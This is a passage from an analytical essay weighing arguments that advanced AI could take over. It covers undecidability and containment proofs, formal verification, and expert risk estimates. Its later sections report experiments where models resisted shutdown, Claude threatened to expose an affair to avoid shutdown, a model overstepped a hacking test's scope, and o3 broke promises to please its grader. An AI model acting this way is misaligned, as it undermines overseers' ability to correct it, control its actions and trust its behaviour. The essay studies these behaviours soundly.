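2. Training therefore produces preferences only loosely related to what the developers wanted. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sugar because it signalled energy, and we now make sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with such preferences would have little use for humans and many uses for their resources.
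4. It would win any conflict.
5. Developers can't learn by trial and error, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods have to work the first time on one that isn't.

The third step relies on instrumental convergence. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), this idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

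The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the second and fifth steps in a review. He argued that evolution couldn't look inside a brain or plan ahead, whereas developers choose the training data, test an AI in a huge range of situations and correct the problems they find. They may still get its goals somewhat wrong, but that need not be catastrophic. If progress is gradual, they can also learn from each generation of AI and use it to help make the next one safe. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden leap. However gradual progress is, there must be a first time that an AI is able to take over, and methods that worked until then may fail.

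Any such AI would have a first real chance to take over the world, just as any new aircraft has a first flight with passengers. Those passengers usually survive because the test flights were so similar. Realistic tests are harder for an AI, because it may recognise a test, whereas an aircraft behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. No test can safely give an AI a real chance to take over, either. This is a strong reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that the methods will fail. "Everyone dies" therefore still depends on a judgement about how badly training transfers, and AI experts disagree about that.

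### Hard to imagine

On November 22, 2026, after the announcement that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that humans could lose control of AI. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could stay in charge of "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, or control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

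The first statement is close to true by definition, since a process that humans controlled would not be fully unconstrained. The second has more content, but it is about what Wang can imagine. To make it an argument, we need the premise that if humans could stay in control, Wang would be able to imagine how. This premise may have some force, because Wang runs a large AI laboratory and has presumably thought about the question. But experts have been wrong about this sort of thing before. In 1733 the mathematician Giovanni Saccheri worked out many consequences of denying Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, and rejected them as repugnant to the nature of a straight line. They turned out to belong to a consistent geometry.

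A proof would have to derive a contradiction from the assumption that humans stay in control, which requires a definition of "1000x smarter". A failure to imagine something can also be cited for either side. Many people can't imagine a computer wanting anything, but that doesn't show that we are safe.

Wang was warning about what happens if nobody constrains the process, and he wanted to persuade people to constrain it. He did not offer a proof or predict doom. In the same statement, he criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable and urged the industry to leave its default path.

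### A test for claims of inevitability

Anyone who says that catastrophe is inevitable should be able to say which conditions they assume will stay the same, how long the catastrophe will take to happen and what would count as an exception.

| Claim | Held fixed | Period | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Ellen: extinction is necessary | Machines stay artificial and self-sufficient, and keep changing | Under 500 years, by Landry's estimate | One such machine ecosystem that coexists with life |
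| Hendrycks: the most influential AIs will probably be selfish | Competition continues and safety measures stay weak | No fixed date | None that would refute it alone, since the claim is about likelihood |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: everyone will die | Methods and understanding like today's | No fixed date | One superintelligence built this way that leaves people alive |
| Wang: human control is hard to imagine | No constraints, or an AI 1,000 times more capable | None | A convincing account of how humans could stay in control |

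The period matters because almost any lasting danger is nearly certain to cause disaster if we wait long enough. A 1% chance of disaster per century adds up to 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99.99% over 100,000. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never reaches 2%. A claim that catastrophe will happen "eventually" therefore needs evidence that the danger won't shrink as people, or the AIs themselves, get better at preventing it.

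Exceptions matter because people can protect a claim from them by redefining its terms. If they say that every AI that avoids the predicted disaster wasn't truly artificial or truly superintelligent, the claim becomes true by definition and is no longer a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim doesn't have this defect, since a superintelligence that left everyone alive would clearly refute it. But nobody can safely build one to find out. Researchers can only test the steps of the argument on weaker systems, and according to the fifth step, they may not learn what they need to know from those tests.

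## What can be proved about controlling an AI

Testing an AI shows only what it does on the inputs its developers try. A proof could cover every input, including those nobody thought of, and because an AI is a program, its behaviour can in principle be studied mathematically. But a theorem from 1936 limits what any general method of checking programs can achieve, and some people have concluded from it that nobody could ever control a superintelligent AI.

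### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will stop, but one that counts up from ten and stops only when it reaches nine will run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no algorithm gets this right in every case.

To see why, suppose such an algorithm, H, exists. It takes the text of a program and an input, and always outputs the correct answer, "stops" or "runs forever". We can then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", G goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", G stops. When we give G its own text, H's answer is about G itself, and G does the opposite. H's answer is therefore wrong, so H can't exist.

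A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. In the halting problem, you can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but you can't confirm that it never stops just by running it, because a program still running after a year might stop later.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of a program's behaviour is trivial if every program has it or none does. Rice's theorem is that every other property of behaviour is undecidable. One example is the property of printing the word "fire". A program that loops forever without printing anything lacks this property, and some other program q has it. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we write a new program that runs p on x without printing anything and then, if p stops, runs q.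 The new program prints "fire" exactly when p stops on x, so an algorithm that could detect this property would solve the halting problem.

The theorem covers what a program does, not how it is written. For example, it doesn't cover whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which we can decide by counting them (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

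### A program that does harm only if another one stops

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the same construction to AI. It assumes, as a best case, that somebody has already written down exactly what counts as harm. It then supposes that an algorithm Harm(R, D) can always determine whether running program R on input D, the state of the world, would harm humans.

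Their test case is a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I and has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

The first step is harmless because T can't affect anything outside itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops. If the algorithm Harm existed, we could run it on HaltHarm to learn whether T stops on I, for every T and I. Turing's theorem rules that out, so no such algorithm exists.

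The proof is correct, but it is easy to confuse its conclusion with two others:

- No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will do harm.
- Nobody can tell whether this particular AI will do harm.
- This particular AI will do harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove only that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmful. For any single program, the question is decidable in this sense, because either an algorithm that always outputs "harmful" or one that always outputs "harmless" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which.

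We may lack a proof of whether a program stops, but for some programs we can find one. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before stopping among machines of the same size. No algorithm can identify them at every size. The best five-state machine known at the time stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others looked as if they would run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that all of those machines run forever and that the record stands.

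Other programs cannot yet be certified as safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action, "opening the safe", if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still an open problem in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program then, but a proof of the conjecture would certify it. The lack of a certificate doesn't make the program dangerous, and nobody has found a counterexample to the conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸.

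*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a system that can run every program doesn't have to run the hard ones, just as most laptops will never run the Goldbach program even though they can.

### From harm to containment

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", by Alfonseca and colleagues, uses a demanding definition of containment. A machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything would prevent all harm but fail this definition, as would one that blocks every harmful program and, by mistake, a single harmless one. We don't usually ask this much of safety measures. A bridge inspector, for example, can keep people safe even if he sometimes closes a bridge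 that would have held.

The definition also requires a verdict before the program runs. If we can watch HaltHarm as it runs, we can easily contain it by stopping it when it reaches step 2. This works because harm in the model is a single labelled operation in the program's language. Real harm isn't labelled, and recognising it in time may be very hard, but that difficulty doesn't come from the halting problem.

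Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that billions of programs run today without any guarantee, and that we are confident "for all practical purposes" that our phones won't start a nuclear war. They say it isn't obvious that we could justify the same confidence about a superintelligence, and that computability theory can't settle the question. That is hard to dispute, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in their paper's title.

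### Machines built to stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) takes Rice's theorem as a reason to design AI differently. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but developers can choose which programs to build. The paper proposes starting from components proven to have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. There are infinitely many such combinations, so this need not be a narrow class.

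The main example is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It always stops, because each layer takes a fixed amount of computation. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so one could in principle try them all and check each output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is hardly practical. A message of 125 characters has about 1,000 bits, which gives roughly 10³⁰¹ cases.

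Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs instead of checking the network. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a default output that it accepts. The proof that every output of the combined system satisfies the judge is then trivial. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that rejects everything harmful.

Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so the software around it imposes a limit. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly in another loop, which may have no limit. Melo and colleagues propose adding one, either as a simple counter or as a cost in the agent's utility function that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter is safer, because the cost stops the agent only if it really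 maximises that function, and training may not produce such an agent.

Stopping on every input makes alignment decidable only if the inputs also have a maximum length, as they do in the neural network example. To see why, take any Turing machine T. We can write a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs "bad" if T has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. This program always stops, but it outputs "bad" for some n exactly when T stops, so no algorithm can decide for all such programs whether they ever output "bad".

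Every real computer has finite memory, which makes it possible in principle to check what it will do. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it runs for longer than 2^m steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every such machine needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case, and about as much memory as the machines it checks. For a machine with only 300 bits of memory, 2^m exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

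### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system at one moment is not enough, because a general AI may rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and argues that no algorithm can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can be permanently certified as safe only if its behaviour has stopped evolving, in which case it is no longer general.

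This is plausible as a claim about one algorithm for all self-modifying systems, but it doesn't hold for every individual system. Suppose a program prints "ok" once, then replaces itself with a version that prints it twice, which replaces itself with one that prints it three times, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can prove by induction that it will never print anything but "ok".

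That program is not intelligent. A more interesting design is a system that adopts a new version of itself only if the new version comes with a proof that it is safe and will apply the same test to its own successor. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too, however capable it becomes. But the system has to reject safe improvements that it can't prove safe, and by Gödel's theorem there may always be some. Gumbau Mezquita counts requirements of this kind as sacrifices of generality. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish how much generality such a system would lose, which is an engineering question.

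The same paper argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, since any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. This difficulty arises if the supervisor has to work out for itself what the other system will do, but not if the supervised system must supply a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker, a small program that people have verified, will reject it. For example, Lean's kernel could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though it could never find one.

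### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle asks a more precise question. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper may run one only if it obeys a fixed rule. The gatekeeper may read the program and take as long as it needs, but each verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
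|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret you were given | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case at about the cost of running the program |

If a program opens the safe, a record of the run proves it, but no record of a program that hasn't opened the safe can rule out that it will do so at the next step. Leaks in the program's reports are harder to detect, because when one run has published a line that the other hasn't, the program may be leaking the secret or the other run may just be slower. A record also can't show whether the program will answer every request, since a missing answer may still arrive and a thousand answers don't guarantee the next one.

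"No" in the table means that no single method works for all programs. Many individual programs are still easy to check. A program that contains no instruction to open the safe, and can't obtain one, will never open it.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when some finite record would settle the question permanently. "Publish a signed statement before acting" is such a rule, because nothing the program does after publishing the statement can undo its compliance. This result could guide people who write rules for AI, but many of the rules we care about most begin with "never", and a program that has obeyed such a rule so far could still break it later.

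Every sound checker also fails to certify some safe program that is not much longer than the checker. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one that the checker accepts. A sound checker accepts no certificate for a program that opens the safe, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was fewer than 1,000 characters longer than its checker. A better checker could certify any of these programs, but it would fail to certify some other safe program.

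### How often the obstruction matters

These theorems are about the worst case. To study ordinary cases, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe programs that the test wrongly passed among the longest programs, where it did worst.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs of 24 instructions let through |
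|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | None |

So among random programs, those that break the rule nearly always do so early. But when each of eight checkers was given a program constructed to contradict it, seven were wrong at every time limit. The only one that was right ran the program for the whole time allowed. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

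This is useful evidence against treating undecidability as an everyday obstacle, with two reservations. The error rates leave out programs that none of the methods could classify, and a program that commits its violation very late is more likely than most to be among them. More importantly, a strong AI is neither a random program nor one written to defeat a given checker. Pérez-Acle doesn't claim to estimate how deployed agents behave. If training produces a system that behaves well only while it expects to be tested, the system will resemble the adversarial programs more than the random ones. Whether training does this is an empirical question, and the theorem and the simulation provide no evidence about it.

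### Claims that control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has long argued that advanced AI is uncontrollable. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he says that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved in principle. The absence of a proof is a good reason to ask developers for evidence before they build something dangerous, but it is not evidence that control is impossible, just as the lack of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2026 was not evidence that it was false.

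Yampolskiy also offers a short argument that complete control is contradictory. Suppose we order an AI to disobey. If it obeys the order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys the order, it obeys. So no AI can obey every order. This is correct, but a lift can't obey every order either, since it can't go up and down at the same time, and the people in charge of it can still switch it off. The argument doesn't show that humans would lose that kind of power over an AI, which is what matters for takeover.

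*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and calls aligning AI by machine learning a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for behaving well in the real world. Yao argues that making a system safe would require examples covering every rule, and that producing those examples would require the list. This would follow if a system could learn a rule only from examples of every kind of case, but the network trained on 992 sums learned to add numbers it had never seen. Networks can also generalise wrongly, so developers have no guarantee of success, but success is still logically possible.

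Two of Yao's arguments have a similar gap. One is that safe policies have zero volume in the space of all policies. But something with zero volume can still be easy to find, as the point ½ is on the line from 0 to 1. The other is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. This means, roughly, that a harmful input is quick to check once found, but that there is probably no fast method that always establishes that none exists. This result is also about the worst case, here for systems flexible enough to produce any pattern of outputs on a large set of inputs. A system that always outputs "I don't know" is easy to verify, and so are some more useful systems. Yao mentions Reluplex, an algorithm that has verified specific properties of particular neural networks.

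### Proving a designed system safe

Even if no method can check every program, developers can still try to build a program together with a proof that it is safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable AGI. In their proposal, AI would write both the software and the proofs, and hardware would refuse to run anything without a valid proof. They stress that greater intelligence doesn't make the mathematically impossible possible. Even a superintelligence can't find a counterexample to a true theorem, so the guarantee holds however intelligent the system is, provided the theorem is about the right property.

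In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which says exactly which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

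The halting problem is no objection to this scheme, because the verifier can reject any system for which it finds no proof. The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification, though. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, what we can infer about the real world is

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters)

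Suppose ε is one in a billion and the second term, the doubt about the bridge premise, is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important. The guarantee for the real world is then a risk of at most about 2%, and a better proof would hardly lower that limit.

Andrew Dickson made this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and a strong guarantee about the physical world would need a detailed model of that world and accurate data about its present state. We have neither for people and societies. For example, if a machine makes DNA to order, we could prove that its software never makes a sequence on a given list. But to prove that it never makes anything that would hurt a person, we would need a model of the human body far better than any biologists have.

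One possible reply to Dickson's objection is that a model can be vague as long as it errs on the side of caution. An engineer does not need to predict the traffic to show that a bridge will carry any load up to 40 tonnes. Similarly, a proof that a computer sends no messages holds whatever anyone outside would have done with them. This works best for specifications about the machine itself. The more a specification covers effects on people, the more the proof depends on a model of people, and the objection then applies in full.

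### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until October 2026, the labor of writing proofs was a serious obstacle to verifying even ordinary software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it could prove anything about it. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

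The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes in software by feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Each test enters a library through a small program called an entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for 239 of these entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not have covered all these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

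Rice's theorem rules out a general checker for "never" rules about behaviour, such as never making a memory error. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that verification was available only for highly restricted programs, and mentioned train scheduling. The 123 libraries, however, are ordinary software that programmers wrote for practical purposes, without proofs in mind. The theorem still holds, but it did not prevent anyone from proving what they wanted to know about these programs.

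The specification states the limits of the proofs. They hold only for a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip (a type of processor with a published design) running Linux, and for test programs that do one thing at a time. They don't show that a library gives correct results, so an image-reading library could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy the specification.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar case. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise some of the company's own software in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, call the bugs real and the result good news. But they say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, and that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models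 become the bottleneck.

### Why "does not take over" is harder to specify

A memory error happens, roughly, when a program tries to read or write memory it isn't allowed to use. Every term in this definition refers to something inside the computer, and engineers agree on what the terms mean. Takeover has only candidate definitions, such as the one based on human influence, meaning how much human plans could still change the probabilities of a list of outcomes.

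| | No memory error | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Where a violation happens | In one computer's memory | Anywhere in the world |
| What the model must describe | A chip and part of an operating system | People, institutions, other AI systems and the physical world |
| What the proof must cover | Every input under 64 MB | Every situation the AI may meet for as long as it runs |
| What remains in dispute | Very little | Which outcomes are on the list, which plans count, and how likely each plan is to work |

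A further difference is that a record of what a program did can prove that it made a memory error, but no record of events can establish how much influence people had. That influence depends on what would have happened if people had followed plans they never tried, and more computing power alone would not supply that information. Pérez-Acle's table has a "yes" for violations of "never open the safe". "Never take over", defined by human influence, would not get one without a trusted model of what people could have done.

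Developers can instead prove narrower things that make takeover less likely. For the exam machine, which answers questions for an hour before the company deletes it, they could specify, and perhaps prove, that the software stops after an hour, sends nothing except answers to the questions, and uses no more than a fixed amount of memory. These properties describe only the software, so concluding that the machine will not take over also requires the premise that an hour of exam answers can't give an AI lasting control, whoever reads them. That premise is very plausible, but it isn't a theorem.

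The premise becomes less plausible as the machine becomes more useful. If a company wants an AI to run a laboratory for a year, it has to let the AI send messages, order supplies and write software. The company could still prove that the AI never spends more than its budget, or that every order has a manager's signature. But safety would depend mostly on what the AI does within those limits, and on whether the manager understands what the orders are for.

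## Judging the risk without a proof

Evidence can support a claim that nobody can prove. No set of axioms implies that smoking causes lung cancer, but smokers get the disease far more often than similar people who don't smoke, and no other explanation fits the figures as well. Bayes' rule, which Orseau and colleagues applied to moving triangles, gives the weight that a piece of evidence deserves. In terms of odds, it is

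odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an AI system would deceive its operators whenever that paid off. It then passes an honesty test that an honest system would pass 99% of the time. If a deceptive system would pass only 10% of the time, the probability of deception falls to about 1%. But if a deceptive system would usually recognise the test, and so pass it 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9%.

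Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware of a test and are adjusting their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He thinks this is already a problem.

### Shutdown experiments

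The experiments that come closest to testing premise 3 of the takeover argument, that an AI's utilities will favour gaining control, look at whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026) discusses the most comprehensive one in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In that experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

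Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and 2% of the time when it was told that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The models may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted. They had been told to solve the problems, and nothing suggested that the shutdown was more than an interruption. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, strengthened the instructions for three leading models by explaining that they could shut down by continuing to ask for the next problem. The resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

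That last result is the most informative because the two explanations lead to different predictions. A model that wanted to survive should resist more when it learns that it will be wiped, whereas a model that was only confused should comply once it has a clear explanation. The original experiment can't separate the two, since both kinds of model might carry on with the maths. Confusion explains Grok 4's 67% less well, because the instructions had already dealt with the conflict between the shutdown and the task.

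However, a model doesn't have to value survival to be dangerous. A model that bypasses a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is behaving as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. It is reassuring that nearly all the models complied once the instructions were clear. But they had little to gain by disobeying, so this is weak evidence of how a system with an ambitious goal and a good chance of achieving it would behave.

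Thorstad also describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless people prevent it. But he denies that this supports the claim that systems will resist shutdown when, if left running, they would destroy humanity's future, which an argument for catastrophe needs. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, which studied a single task, no model could do any serious harm, and most of the thirteen models gave little sign of a lasting problem.

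Some evidence comes from outside invented scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This is clear evidence that a model may overstep its limits while pursuing a task. It is weaker evidence about premise 3, because the task was a hacking exercise and a model can go too far in one without wanting control.

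### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the model. The model might learn to do whatever the grader approves of instead of what its developers intended, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

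Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and company memos, that described the grader as preferring one style of code and users as preferring another. The styles differed on points with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the grader's supposed preferred style, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers repeated the experiment with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an imaginary European law as a control.

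Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. When the researchers set those other authorities against one another, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

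The next test involved a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

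In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so it had apparently been acting as if finishing the task was what mattered. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

The method seems reasonably sound. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party, it mostly identified the right party, though it did badly with a model trained to please users. But all the evidence of a trend comes from one training run, most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The models studied also lacked safety training, so they were not the ones OpenAI released.

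This study is evidence about premise 2, that the AI will choose much as an expected utility maximiser does. Turner came to doubt that training on rewards produces systems that try to get rewards, but the late version of o3 looks more like a system that does, because its choices shifted with its beliefs about what would score well. The evidence for premise 3 is indirect, because a model could try to score well without trying to control the world. Højmark and colleagues warn, however, that in the extreme a model might try to seize the reward process itself.

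The result also weakens other evidence, such as scores on honesty tests. A model that is honest because it predicts that the grader rewards honesty will score well, but we can't infer from its score what it would do when nobody is grading.

### Low risk for lack of ability

Premise 4 is that an AI which tries to gain control will succeed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating was "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends that rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more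 often than the company believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

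The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The reason for a low estimate matters because some reasons stop applying sooner than others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system would try to take over if it could, and a 0.1% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The risk is then 0.02%. If its successor is just as likely to try but has a 25% chance of success, the risk is 5%. The total alone would not show that this 250-fold increase came from the system's greater chance of success and not from worse training methods.

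Capabilities are growing quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared far more internal data, METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This supports premise 1, that people will build a strong AI, and suggests that reassurance based on limited ability may not last long.

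### How far experts disagree

Christiano opened his lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

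The statement carries some weight because Christiano used to be more hopeful. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. That makes his warning better evidence than one from someone who would have given it regardless. He changed his mind partly because AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results within about a month. These results are strong evidence about capability, and so about premises 1 and 4, but they don't show what goals a system has.

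Thorstad has considered many of the same arguments and is unconvinced. He grants that models sometimes resist shutdown, but thinks that neither the theorems nor the experiments support the claim of a serious risk of catastrophe without substantial further assumptions. He and Christiano could agree about every experiment described so far and still disagree about how well the results apply to systems capable of taking over.

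Surveys show the same spread of opinion among less well-known researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the journal version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

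Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions presupposed that AI is an existential threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was one of about 20,000 people invited, and that half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Only about one person in seven replied. If everyone else would have given a lower figure, the true share is about 7%. That assumption is extreme, but the survey alone can't rule it out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and blames misunderstandings for its poor reputation with some critics.

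The wording of the question affects the forecast. The survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but the equivalent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

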